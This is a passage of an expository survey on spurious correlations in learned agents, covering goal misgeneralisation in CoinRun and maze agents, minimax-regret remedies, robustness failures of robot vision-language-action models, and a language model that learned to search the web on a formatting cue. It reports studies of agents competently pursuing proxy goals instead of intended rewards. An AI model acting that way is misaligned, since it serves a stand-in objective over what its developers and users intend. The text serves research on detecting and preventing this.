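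Sobol Mark and colleagues trace the failure to the demonstrations, which cover only a few of the possible histories. In a simulated task where the robot had to press buttons in a fixed order, they trained its network to track how many it had pressed. This improved the count on unseen demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs the accuracy of the count fell from 86% to 18%, and task success from 56% to 19%. Giving the policy only a few key moments from the past raised average success on the real tasks to 53.6%. On one of these tasks, the policy with the full history caught up once it had enough demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues' account would predict.

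Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, report another case in which extra information hurt performance. They trained a small module to correct a large robot model by predicting the difference between a human operator's action and the model's. In a simulated placement task, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the module raised success to 95.0%, but success fell to 40.0% when the module also received the large model's action as input.

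Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion. They prove that with this input, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action, which the module can do by cancelling the large model's action and starting again. A small module with few examples may fail because that task is hard, so its failure is weaker evidence of a spurious correlation than the driving results are.

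## Agents that pursue something that only stood for the reward in training

A cloned driver that never releases its brake achieves nothing. The agent that slid across the ice in the T-maze also failed, but it walked competently to the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent loses its skill in the new environment. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent still acts capably there but earns little reward, because it appears to optimise something other than the reward it trained on. The paper calls the training reward, $R$, the intended objective, and the reward the agent appears to optimise, $R'$, the behavioural objective.

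*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided the obstacles, followed the partner and kept collecting penalties, even though its observations included its past rewards. It scored far worse than a random policy. The main reason to treat goal misgeneralisation separately is that a skilled agent can do more damage than a helpless one.

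### Two necessary conditions

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work after a change, because otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions. Second, there must be a proxy, a reward $R'$ that is correlated with the intended reward in training but diverges from it in the test. CoinRun meets both conditions if there are enough training levels, and the proxy is reaching the right-hand end of the level.

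These conditions are not sufficient, because they would also hold if the agent had learned to fetch the coin. The inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm determines which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier than the intended objective, either because the proxies depend on simpler features (the simplicity bias of classifiers) or because they provide feedback more often.

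### Coins, cheese and keys

In the CoinRun experiment, the agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

PPO trains two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept running right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

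In the first maze experiment, a mouse was trained with cheese in the upper right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner. In the keys-and-chests task, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key let the agent open another chest. In test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

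Collecting keys earned no reward until the agent opened a chest, so keys, unlike the coin's position, were never a perfect substitute for the reward. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in which the agent's own success changes its situation. Their agent was rewarded for gathering apples and could also pick up shields, which destroy monsters. Monsters were nearly always present in its 25-step training episodes, so shields were useful. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

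### Whether the agents ignore the coin and the cheese

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins. Their baseline was a policy that moved right at random, sometimes jumping. They also tested two versions of their own agent, ACE, which used unlabeled test levels to form two hypotheses about the reward.

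| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person picked the right hypothesis | 71.70% |

With so many levels, chance can't explain the 3.6-point difference between the first two rows. But the standard agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, which Armstrong and colleagues consider a plausible explanation for the difference. In one level, the agent jumped against the right wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. The last row shows that a much better score was possible on these levels.

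A better control is to test the same agent with an invisible coin, which keeps its other skills the same. Shah and colleagues did this when they replicated the CoinRun experiment, and their agent earned nearly the same rewards whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed visible coins less often than that, so the coin probably had some influence on it. The two groups used different training algorithms and networks, which may explain why their results differ.

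The agent's internal features don't clearly show what it learned to pursue. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of these experiments, one feature of a CoinRun network seemed to detect coins on ordinary levels. But on levels with moved coins, several features responded to coins but also to saws or patches of ground. Jacob Hilton, who helped develop the method used to study these features, commented that the network had been trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the moved coin wasn't the only change.

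The cheese still influenced the behavior of at least one maze agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. In about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close by, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance.

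Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer of the network tracked the cheese. Changing just one of that layer's 32,768 activations often sent the mouse towards a place the researchers had picked, though this didn't work for every place. The network therefore represented the cheese's location and used it, but also tended to head for the corner.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random, so that position played no part, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). If the intended objective was to reach lines, this was goal misgeneralisation. The agent could not have learned from training whether colour or shape mattered, because the target was always a yellow line.

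Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more particular cause for this apparent preference for colour. Shrinking the image for the agent had made the line vanish about half the time and the gem only about 20%. After correcting this and simplifying the maze, they trained over 1,000 agents. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line.

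The agent receives separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that relies on the red channel can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that relies on the green channel can detect both, and the line has the familiar shape. The random seed alone could determine which channel an agent came to rely on. Channel preference explained 56% of the variation in how strongly agents on a black background preferred the gem to a red line, so it was not the only cause. Only one of 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line after training on a white line.

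In the mazes used in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), shape affected agents' choices more than colour did. Agents therefore do not always prefer colour, and a developer could hardly have predicted the yellow-gem result from the task alone.

### How many exceptions are enough

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. A reader of the 2021 account noted that the failure rate fell to about a third, while capability failures became more frequent.

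This is a large effect for a small incentive. When 2% of coins are placed at random, a policy that runs right and ignores coins loses less than 1% of its training reward, assuming it still collects a misplaced coin about 55% of the time, as in the tests by Armstrong and colleagues. One possible explanation is shortcut saturation, in which the levels where the shortcut fails soon produce most of the gradient, but Langosco and colleagues did not measure this.

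The replication by Shah and colleagues varied the range of positions instead. Agents that trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear within a region in the upper right corner and widened that region step by step. The agent got better at reaching cheese placed anywhere, but it kept using location until the region was quite large. When the region is small, heading for the corner still takes the agent most of the way to the cheese, which may be why it was so slow to stop relying on location.

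In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain why rare exceptions can fail to correct a policy. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy there can lose a substantial part of the intended reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may return that policy. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 2%, a mouse that always runs to the corner can score well enough for training to stop.

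Their remedy is to train against the levels where the policy does worst compared with what was possible. The regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The corner-seeking mouse scores well on average but has a large regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, however rare such levels are. If the agent can tell which level it is in, some policy has zero regret everywhere. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so also on average after deployment.

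In practice, an adversary searches for levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with ordinary training in three grid mazes:

- With the cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training misgeneralised until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%.
- With the cheese usually on a dish, ordinary training needed only about 1%.
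- With keys and chests, ordinary training again needed about 10%, but it still did better than one of the regret-based methods.

The exception in the last task arose because that method estimated the best possible reward from the highest reward achieved so far. An agent that overcollects keys rarely achieves a high reward when chests are scarce, so the method underestimated the agent's regret and did not select the levels needed for training. When the researchers supplied the true maximum, the most flexible adversary worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tested, down to 0.001%.

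The guarantee also assumes that developers can create the distinguishing levels and give correct rewards in them. When training started without any distinguishing levels, regret training succeeded only if the adversary could edit ordinary levels into distinguishing ones. If the coin can never leave the right end of the level in training, neither regret nor average reward can distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that pursues the right end.

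### Whether "goal" adds anything to "spurious feature"

Goal misgeneralisation resembles shortcut learning, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that it emphasises shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. An agent that pursues the right end of a level can find a way there in a level it has never played, whereas a fixed series of jumps that happens to lead there would fail as soon as the obstacles changed. When we say that an agent has a goal, we are therefore also predicting which parts of its behaviour will survive a change.

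The definition of Langosco and colleagues turns this into a comparison of two explanations for a trajectory $\tau$. One is that it came from an agent optimising some reward $R$. The other is that it came from a device $d$, a policy that follows a rule without optimising anything:

$$p_{agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward or device. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and, on average, $p_{agt}(\tau) > p_{dev}(\tau)$. In a test on a grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability that an agent had produced a route that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and about 7% for a route that wandered at random until it met a memorised path.

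This was an easy test, because the researchers wrote the routes themselves and every accessible square was on the list of possible goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. The prior matters because any behaviour optimises some reward, such as one given for exactly that behaviour. The definition also doesn't require that the agent could have achieved the intended objective in the new environment. Shah and colleagues add this requirement, and consider it met if a little further training or prompting would make the model do the task well.

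Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation broadly enough to include classifiers. They count the pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues as an example, with "detect the hospital" as its misgeneralised goal. The word "goal" seems to add nothing here, since the classifier doesn't take a series of actions that it could adapt to an obstacle. Shah and colleagues claim only that the model's behaviour is consistent with a goal, not that it has a desire or any internal representation of a goal.

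Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object more generally to the concept of goal-directedness. If a mouse runs to some cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and the same run fits all three. They conclude that goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective property of the system. The CoinRun agent has a similar problem, because we would infer different goals from its actor and its critic. But experiments can reduce some of this ambiguity, as the permeable wall did for the actor.

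Evidence from inside a network can also help show what an agent is pursuing. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* identified a representation of the cheese that could be changed to redirect the mouse, so the representation affects the mouse's behaviour and doesn't merely label it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends combining behavioural tests with this kind of evidence, partly because an agent that fails a task may have the goal but lack the ability.

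Brown and Young tested whether the preferences of misgeneralising agents are consistent enough to predict. They trained 108 agents, some to reach one object and others to reach one object and then, in a second stage of training, another. They recorded which object each agent chose in 276 pairs, many of which included unfamiliar colours or shapes. From these choices they fitted a score for each object for each agent, much as chess ratings are calculated from the results of games. In 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, so an agent's latest reward alone did not determine what it pursued.

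Using a larger set of 298 agents, Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. The model calculates an object's value by adding learned weights for its colour and shape. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. The model therefore represents an agent's goal as a set of weights on features, some of them spurious. At least in these mazes, an agent can be described both as pursuing a goal and as relying on spurious correlations.

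## Robot policies and tool-using language models built on large pretrained models

The agents in the maze and platform games learned everything from their training levels. Robot developers now usually start from a large model pretrained on a huge variety of images and text, then train it further on their own tasks. This final training data is often narrow, with a few dozen demonstrations of each task, the same few tables and one camera position. Larger pretrained image classifiers did better on rare groups, so broad pretraining might also keep a robot from relying on quirks of its final data.

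A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects, provides demonstrations for four groups of ten tasks. The usual test measures how often the trained model succeeds at the same 40 tasks.

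### Seven changes to familiar tasks

Many models now succeed in over 95% of ordinary LIBERO trials. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested how much of this success survives when one aspect of the test changes. They used seven kinds of change and ten models, five of which appear here with their success rates in percent:

| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
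|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

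Averaged over all ten models, scores fell by about 62 points when the camera was moved and about 60 when the arm's starting pose changed, compared with about 23 when the background changed. Some of the camera changes were large, since the camera could end up at twice its original distance, although Fei and colleagues call all these changes modest.

Changes in background, which misled the cow classifier, reduced performance the least here. Pretraining may be part of the reason, because web images show objects against many kinds of background but don't show which arm movement goes with which view. It can't be the whole reason, since OpenVLA is also pretrained and fell to 25.3% with new backgrounds.

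Some of the robustness came from the wrist camera, which moves with the gripper. The tests moved only the other camera, which watches the scene from outside. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials, but success fell to nearly zero when both cameras were blacked out.

Newer models do better. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released systems on the same changed tasks and on LIBERO-Para, a separate set of reworded instructions. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy are world-action models, which also learn by predicting video.

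| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Reworded (LIBERO-Para) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 71.3 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 93.7 | 82.2 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 40.2 | 55.6 | 94.5 | 75.7 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 74.3 |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 94.2 | 51.2 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6 | 72.7 | 52.6 | 98.5 | 70.5 |

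(Wang and colleagues describe the starting-pose column as a change in the robot's appearance or body, but the LIBERO-Plus tasks behind it change the arm's initial joint angles. Only the results for $\pi_{0.5}$, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM fully meet their own standard of evidence.)

The six systems averaged 58% with a moved camera and 60% with a changed starting pose. This is a large improvement on the ten earlier models, which averaged about 26% and 27% on the same tasks, but the newer systems still score nearly 40 points lower than on the ordinary test. The ordinary test does not reveal this weakness. All six scores on it are within 1.6 points of one another, and the system that scored highest on it scored lowest with a moved camera.

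### Instructions that the robot ignores

A success rate doesn't show why a robot failed. Rewording the instruction had lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 16 points, which could mean either that the model understands language well or that it hardly uses the instruction. To find out which, Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction. Its success rate barely changed on the tasks that vary which object to pick up, and fell substantially only on the longest tasks.

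They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell to nearly zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. If each training scene comes with only one task, the instruction and the look of the scene both identify the task in every demonstration, just as shape and background both identified the animal for the 50 cows on grass and 50 camels on sand. Here the instruction is the core feature and the look of the scene is the spurious one.

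In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report similar results on LIBERO-PRO, another set of changed LIBERO tasks. In one example, a model trained to put a wine bottle on a rack has to put it on the stove instead. When the task changed like this, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 0.8% of the time and the older $\pi_0$ never did. The Leap-VLA model did best, at 20.4%. When the object named in the instruction was missing, a version of that model trained only on successful demonstrations still handled whatever was on the table. None of its training examples had shown a robot staying still.

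However, the newer models do not ignore instructions completely, since the six systems lost between 16 and 45 points on LIBERO-Para when the instructions were reworded. The model $\pi_{0.5}$ was sensitive to rewording but still almost never managed a changed task. Both results would make sense if it used familiar wording mainly to select a practised routine, though neither study tested this directly. The size of the effect also depends on which set of reworded instructions is used. Wang and colleagues found that the same six systems averaged 70.9% on LIBERO-Para and 84.3% on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, with a different ranking.

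In *RoboPRO* (2026), Li, Eret and colleagues trained $\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$ and X-VLA on 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in four furnished environments, with 20 wordings of each instruction. New and harder wordings lowered success by 6 to 8 points, while blur, new lighting and small shifts of the image did no harm. Each environment has 20 tasks, so the robot can't infer the task from the furniture alone, although it might infer it from the objects in an uncluttered scene. The benchmark doesn't include large camera moves or new starting poses, so its results don't contradict those from LIBERO.

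### Objects tied to places and to skills

LIBERO-Plus changed the object layout by adding unfamiliar objects to the scene or moving the target object. Adding objects did little harm to five of the models, including $\pi_0$ and UniVLA, but moving the target did much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually is rather than what it is. If so, they resemble the CoinRun agent that ran to the coin's old position. When positions were swapped in LIBERO-PRO, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded only 20.8% of the time.

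However, a displaced object also requires a different reach, so a robot could recognise it correctly and still miss. Researchers can attribute the miss to a spurious feature only if the robot has already practised every movement that the new task requires.

In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) came close to this with a real robot arm. In one scenario, they gave it 16 demonstrations of rotating a carrot by 90 degrees and 16 of moving a banana back by 5 cm, then asked it to rotate the banana. Each trial earned one point for choosing the right object, one for the right kind of movement and one for finishing the task.

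Over four such scenarios, $\pi_{0.5}$ earned 95.8% of the points on the trained pairs and 38.2% on the swapped ones. It nearly always went to the right object, but then usually made the movement it had been trained to make with that object. For example, it moved the banana back instead of rotating it. The robot could perform both movements, and a banana is not much harder to turn than a carrot. The model had learned to choose the movement from the object's identity, which was a spurious feature. The fine-tuning data was extremely narrow, with only 32 demonstrations per scenario, but pretraining on far more robot data had not prevented the problem.

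### A camera angle that replaces the instruction

To measure how often a policy takes a shortcut, researchers can build one into the training data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained models on two LIBERO tasks that involve bowls in different places, and filmed each task from its own camera angle. In the crossed test, they combined each instruction with the other task's angle. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempted the task that belonged to the camera angle. These are averages over three training runs, with the largest difference between the two angles:

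| Model | Success, trained pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA on an older vision-language model | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA without pretraining on robot actions | 34% | 4% | 17% |

All the models trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone can't explain these differences. SmolVLA never followed the camera angle, although it is much smaller than $\pi_0$. It still failed in nine out of ten crossed trials, because a model that avoids the shortcut must also carry out the task from an angle that was never paired with that task in training.

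In a second simulator, the robot had to place a block on a left or right mat, and the background colour matched the side. SmolVLA, which was pretrained on robot actions, again had a shortcut rate of 0%, but the rate was 100% when its action-producing part started from random weights. So pretraining can determine which of two rules a model learns when both fit narrow training data equally well. But $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ were also pretrained on robot actions, and both had a shortcut rate of 100% in the same test. A stronger vision-language model did not reliably help either. Gerigk and colleagues built a version of SmolVLA on Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best general benchmark scores of the models they tried, and this version had a high shortcut rate.

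On a real robot, SmolVLA never followed the colour of a cup when colour was the only cue. When a towel in the background also matched the task, it followed the cues in 11 of 40 crossed trials (27.5%), all run with a single trained model.

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for the shortcut inside the networks. Let $h(x)$ be the model's internal representation of the coming action in a crossed trial $x$. Let $c_{task}$ be its average representation for the trained pair with the same instruction, and $c_{cue}$ the average for the trained pair with the same camera angle. Their "action margin" is

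$$m(x) = \frac{\|h(x) - c_{task}\| - \|h(x) - c_{cue}\|}{\|c_{task} - c_{cue}\|}$$

The margin equals 1 if the representation matches the camera angle's usual task and −1 if it matches the instruction. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate, even though it uses only the first image of each trial and the robot never has to move.

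The researchers then cut off one type of input at a time, layer by layer, in three of the models. In the early layers of all three, visual information pushed the action towards the task associated with the camera angle. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction pushed it back in later layers, while in $\pi_0$ the instruction's effect was weak or in the wrong direction. SmolVLA was therefore robust even though the camera angle influenced its early layers.

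### Missing geometric skill

The camera angle was a spurious feature in that experiment because it differed between the tasks. In ordinary LIBERO training, the camera is fixed for each scene, and moving it causes a different kind of failure.

Suppose a camera hangs above a table and a robot has to reach for an object at position $x$. If the camera sits $k$ to the right of its usual place, the object appears at $u = x - k$ in the image. In training, $k = 0$, so the rule "reach to $u$" always works. If someone then moves the camera 10 cm sideways, every reach misses by 10 cm, even if the model recognises every object and interprets every instruction correctly.

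The image position $u$ is technically a spurious feature, since it predicts the right reach only while the camera stays in place. But the model had no better feature to use unless it could infer the camera's position. It lacks that skill, whereas the robot that moved the banana back had the right instruction but used something else.

Tsagkas and colleagues built a model for which the LIBERO simulator marked exactly which part of the image the target occupied, so the model did not need to recognise the object. Its success rate still fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. The researchers explain that it had learned a link between image positions and arm movements that holds only for the training camera. The same model earned 91.7% of the points on the swapped skills and objects, so handling those changes well did not protect it from a change of camera. The researchers suggest that $\pi_{0.5}$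 handles new cameras better because its pretraining covered many viewpoints and robots.

If the skill itself is intact and only the link between image and movement is off, a small correction should be enough. In the table example, one demonstration from the new camera position reveals $k$, and adding $k$ corrects every later reach. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, tried something similar with $\pi_{0.5}$. They left the model as it was, except that they rescaled and shifted its visual features $F$:

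$$\hat{F} = (1 + \gamma) \odot F + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ each contain 2,048 adjustable numbers, one per feature, and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. With one demonstration per task from the new view, success rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. Adjusting 4.7 million parameters inside the visual part raised it to 90.8%, about the same as the 90.3% from adjusting 467 million parameters throughout the model. (The starting figure is lower than the 70.6% in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* because the two studies used different camera positions.)

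Li and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its ability to plan and move when the camera view changes, and that it fails because of how it represents space. The first conclusion is convincing, because a repair of about 4,000 numbers could hardly store 40 new tasks. I am less certain that spatial representation is to blame, since a correction in a later part of the model might have worked as well. The title also overstates the result, because someone has to notice that the camera has moved and supply new demonstrations. The experiment shows how little the repair requires, while LIBERO-Plus measures how models perform without one.

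Failures from a changed starting pose are harder to diagnose. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations from varied scenes. With a moved camera, it succeeded 92.8% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a version trained on all the ordinary tasks. With a changed starting pose, it succeeded only 30.3% of the time, compared with 21.7%. The demonstrations may not contain the movements an arm needs from a new pose, in which case the model lacks a skill. But they also report that some models replay a memorised movement without using the camera images. For those models, the usual pose has become a spurious cue for the next movement, much like the previous action for a driving model trained by imitation. Success rates can't distinguish between these two explanations. The problem isn't inherent to VLAs, since $\pi_{0.5}$ now succeeds 75% of the time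 from new poses.

Tests in cluttered scenes show most directly whether pretraining makes up for narrow fine-tuning data. *RoboPRO* places obstacles in the arm's usual path, so the robot has to go around them. It trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 8,000 demonstrations without obstacles and tested it on 12 tasks. The model succeeded 71.2% of the time in clear scenes and 23.8% in cluttered ones. When half of the 8,000 demonstrations contained obstacles, the rates were 77.9% and 50.2%. Evidently, either pretraining had not taught the model to steer around obstacles on this robot, or fine-tuning had overwritten that skill. The failure again looks mostly like a missing skill, although the extra objects also caused some confusion about the target.

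### A formatting cue that triggers a web search

Language models can learn to choose tools based on spurious features. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Searching helps with the factual questions, and running code helps with many of the maths problems.

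The researchers added a cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. In separate runs, the cue was a label resembling an entry in a web index, the word "reference" in brackets, or an instruction to put the final answer between two tags. None of these affects whether a search is useful. They then gave the trained model new maths problems with and without the cue, and measured

$$\Delta = P(\text{search} \mid \text{problem with cue}) - P(\text{search} \mid \text{problem without cue})$$

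The problem is the same in both terms, so only the cue can cause a difference. The table gives the two search rates in percent, followed by $\Delta$. The maths problems used in training come from DeepMath, and GSM8K contains easier problems that the model had not trained on.

| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6 and 2.7 (+19.9) | 40.1 and 0.9 (+39.2) |
| Answer between tags | 23.4 and 1.7 (+21.7) | 9.5 and 0.0 (+9.5) |
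| Reference label | 9.5 and 1.8 (+7.7) | 21.3 and 1.2 (+20.1) |

Before training, none of the cues changed the search rate by more than 0.4 points. The model could already solve about 90% of the GSM8K problems at that stage, so it searched because of a spurious feature, not because it lacked the skill to solve them.

A developer who checked only the answers could easily miss it. With the web-index label, the model searched on 20% more of the DeepMath problems, but its accuracy was 53.4% compared with 54.0% without the label. It could ignore the search results and carry on. (The answer-tag cue did more damage, lowering accuracy on GSM8K from 93.4% to 81.6%.)

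The model also learned the shortcut when many training questions were exceptions to it. Yang and colleagues varied the share of questions with the answer-tag cue that were factual rather than mathematical. On DeepMath, $\Delta$ was 21.7 points at 100%, 12.1 at 90%, 11.7 at 80% and zero at 70%. The sharp drop at 70% may not be reliable, since each setting had only one training run of 30 steps. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. The difference is probably due to the reward, because an agent loses points when it runs past a coin, but a model isn't penalised for a needless search if its answer is correct. When the researchers had a second language model judge each tool call and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary one, the model almost stopped searching on maths problems.

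The reverse experiment failed to produce a shortcut. Yang and colleagues added cues associated with programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems, but the model did not then run noticeably more code on factual questions. They note that its accuracy during training had risen from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but had stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever precedes a reward, so the model can learn to associate a cue with a tool only if it is learning to use that tool successfully. They infer that more capable agents may be more prone to such shortcuts, but one pair of tasks is limited evidence for this, since the two differ in many other ways.

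In a further test, the researchers put the programming cues on the factual questions, so that these cues predicted searching as perfectly as the web-index label had. Needless searches now rose by at most 3.5 points, compared with up to 39.2 before, although the task and the correlation in the training data were the same. The model had presumably learned from its pretraining text that web indexes go with searching and notebook headers don't, and it adopted a shortcut much more readily when it matched this association.

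## Changing the training data so that the spurious feature stops predicting

The language model that searched the web whenever a question contained a formatting cue did not do so after training on data in which 30% of the questions with the cue were maths problems. The network and the reward were the same. Varying the data in this way helps because it breaks the link between the spurious feature and the right answer, whereas adding more of the original kind of data leaves that link in place.

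The cow and camel photographs make the difference easy to count. Suppose a developer adds either 100 photographs in the old proportions or a smaller number that all contradict the background rule:

| Training data | Cows on grass | Cows on sand | Camels on grass | Camels on sand | Background rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| 100 more in the old proportions | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
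| 20 more exceptions instead | 45 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 75% |
| 80 more exceptions instead | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 50% |

On the original data, the background rule made 10 errors and a shape rule made 12, all on unclear animals. Adding 100 ordinary photographs doubles both counts, so the background rule still has the lower training error. Adding the 20 exceptions instead gives the background rule 30 errors and the shape rule about 14. The exceptions also reduce the weight that gradient descent gives to the background. In the simple linear model with equally clear animals, the spurious weight would settle near $\frac{1}{2}\ln 3 \approx 0.55$ instead of $\frac{1}{2}\ln 9 \approx 1.1$, whereas the 100 ordinary photographs would leave it at 1.1.

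In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), robot policies likewise handled unfamiliar places and objects much better as the number of training environments and objects grew. Extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping, and training on a quarter of the demonstrations gave about the same results as training on all of them.

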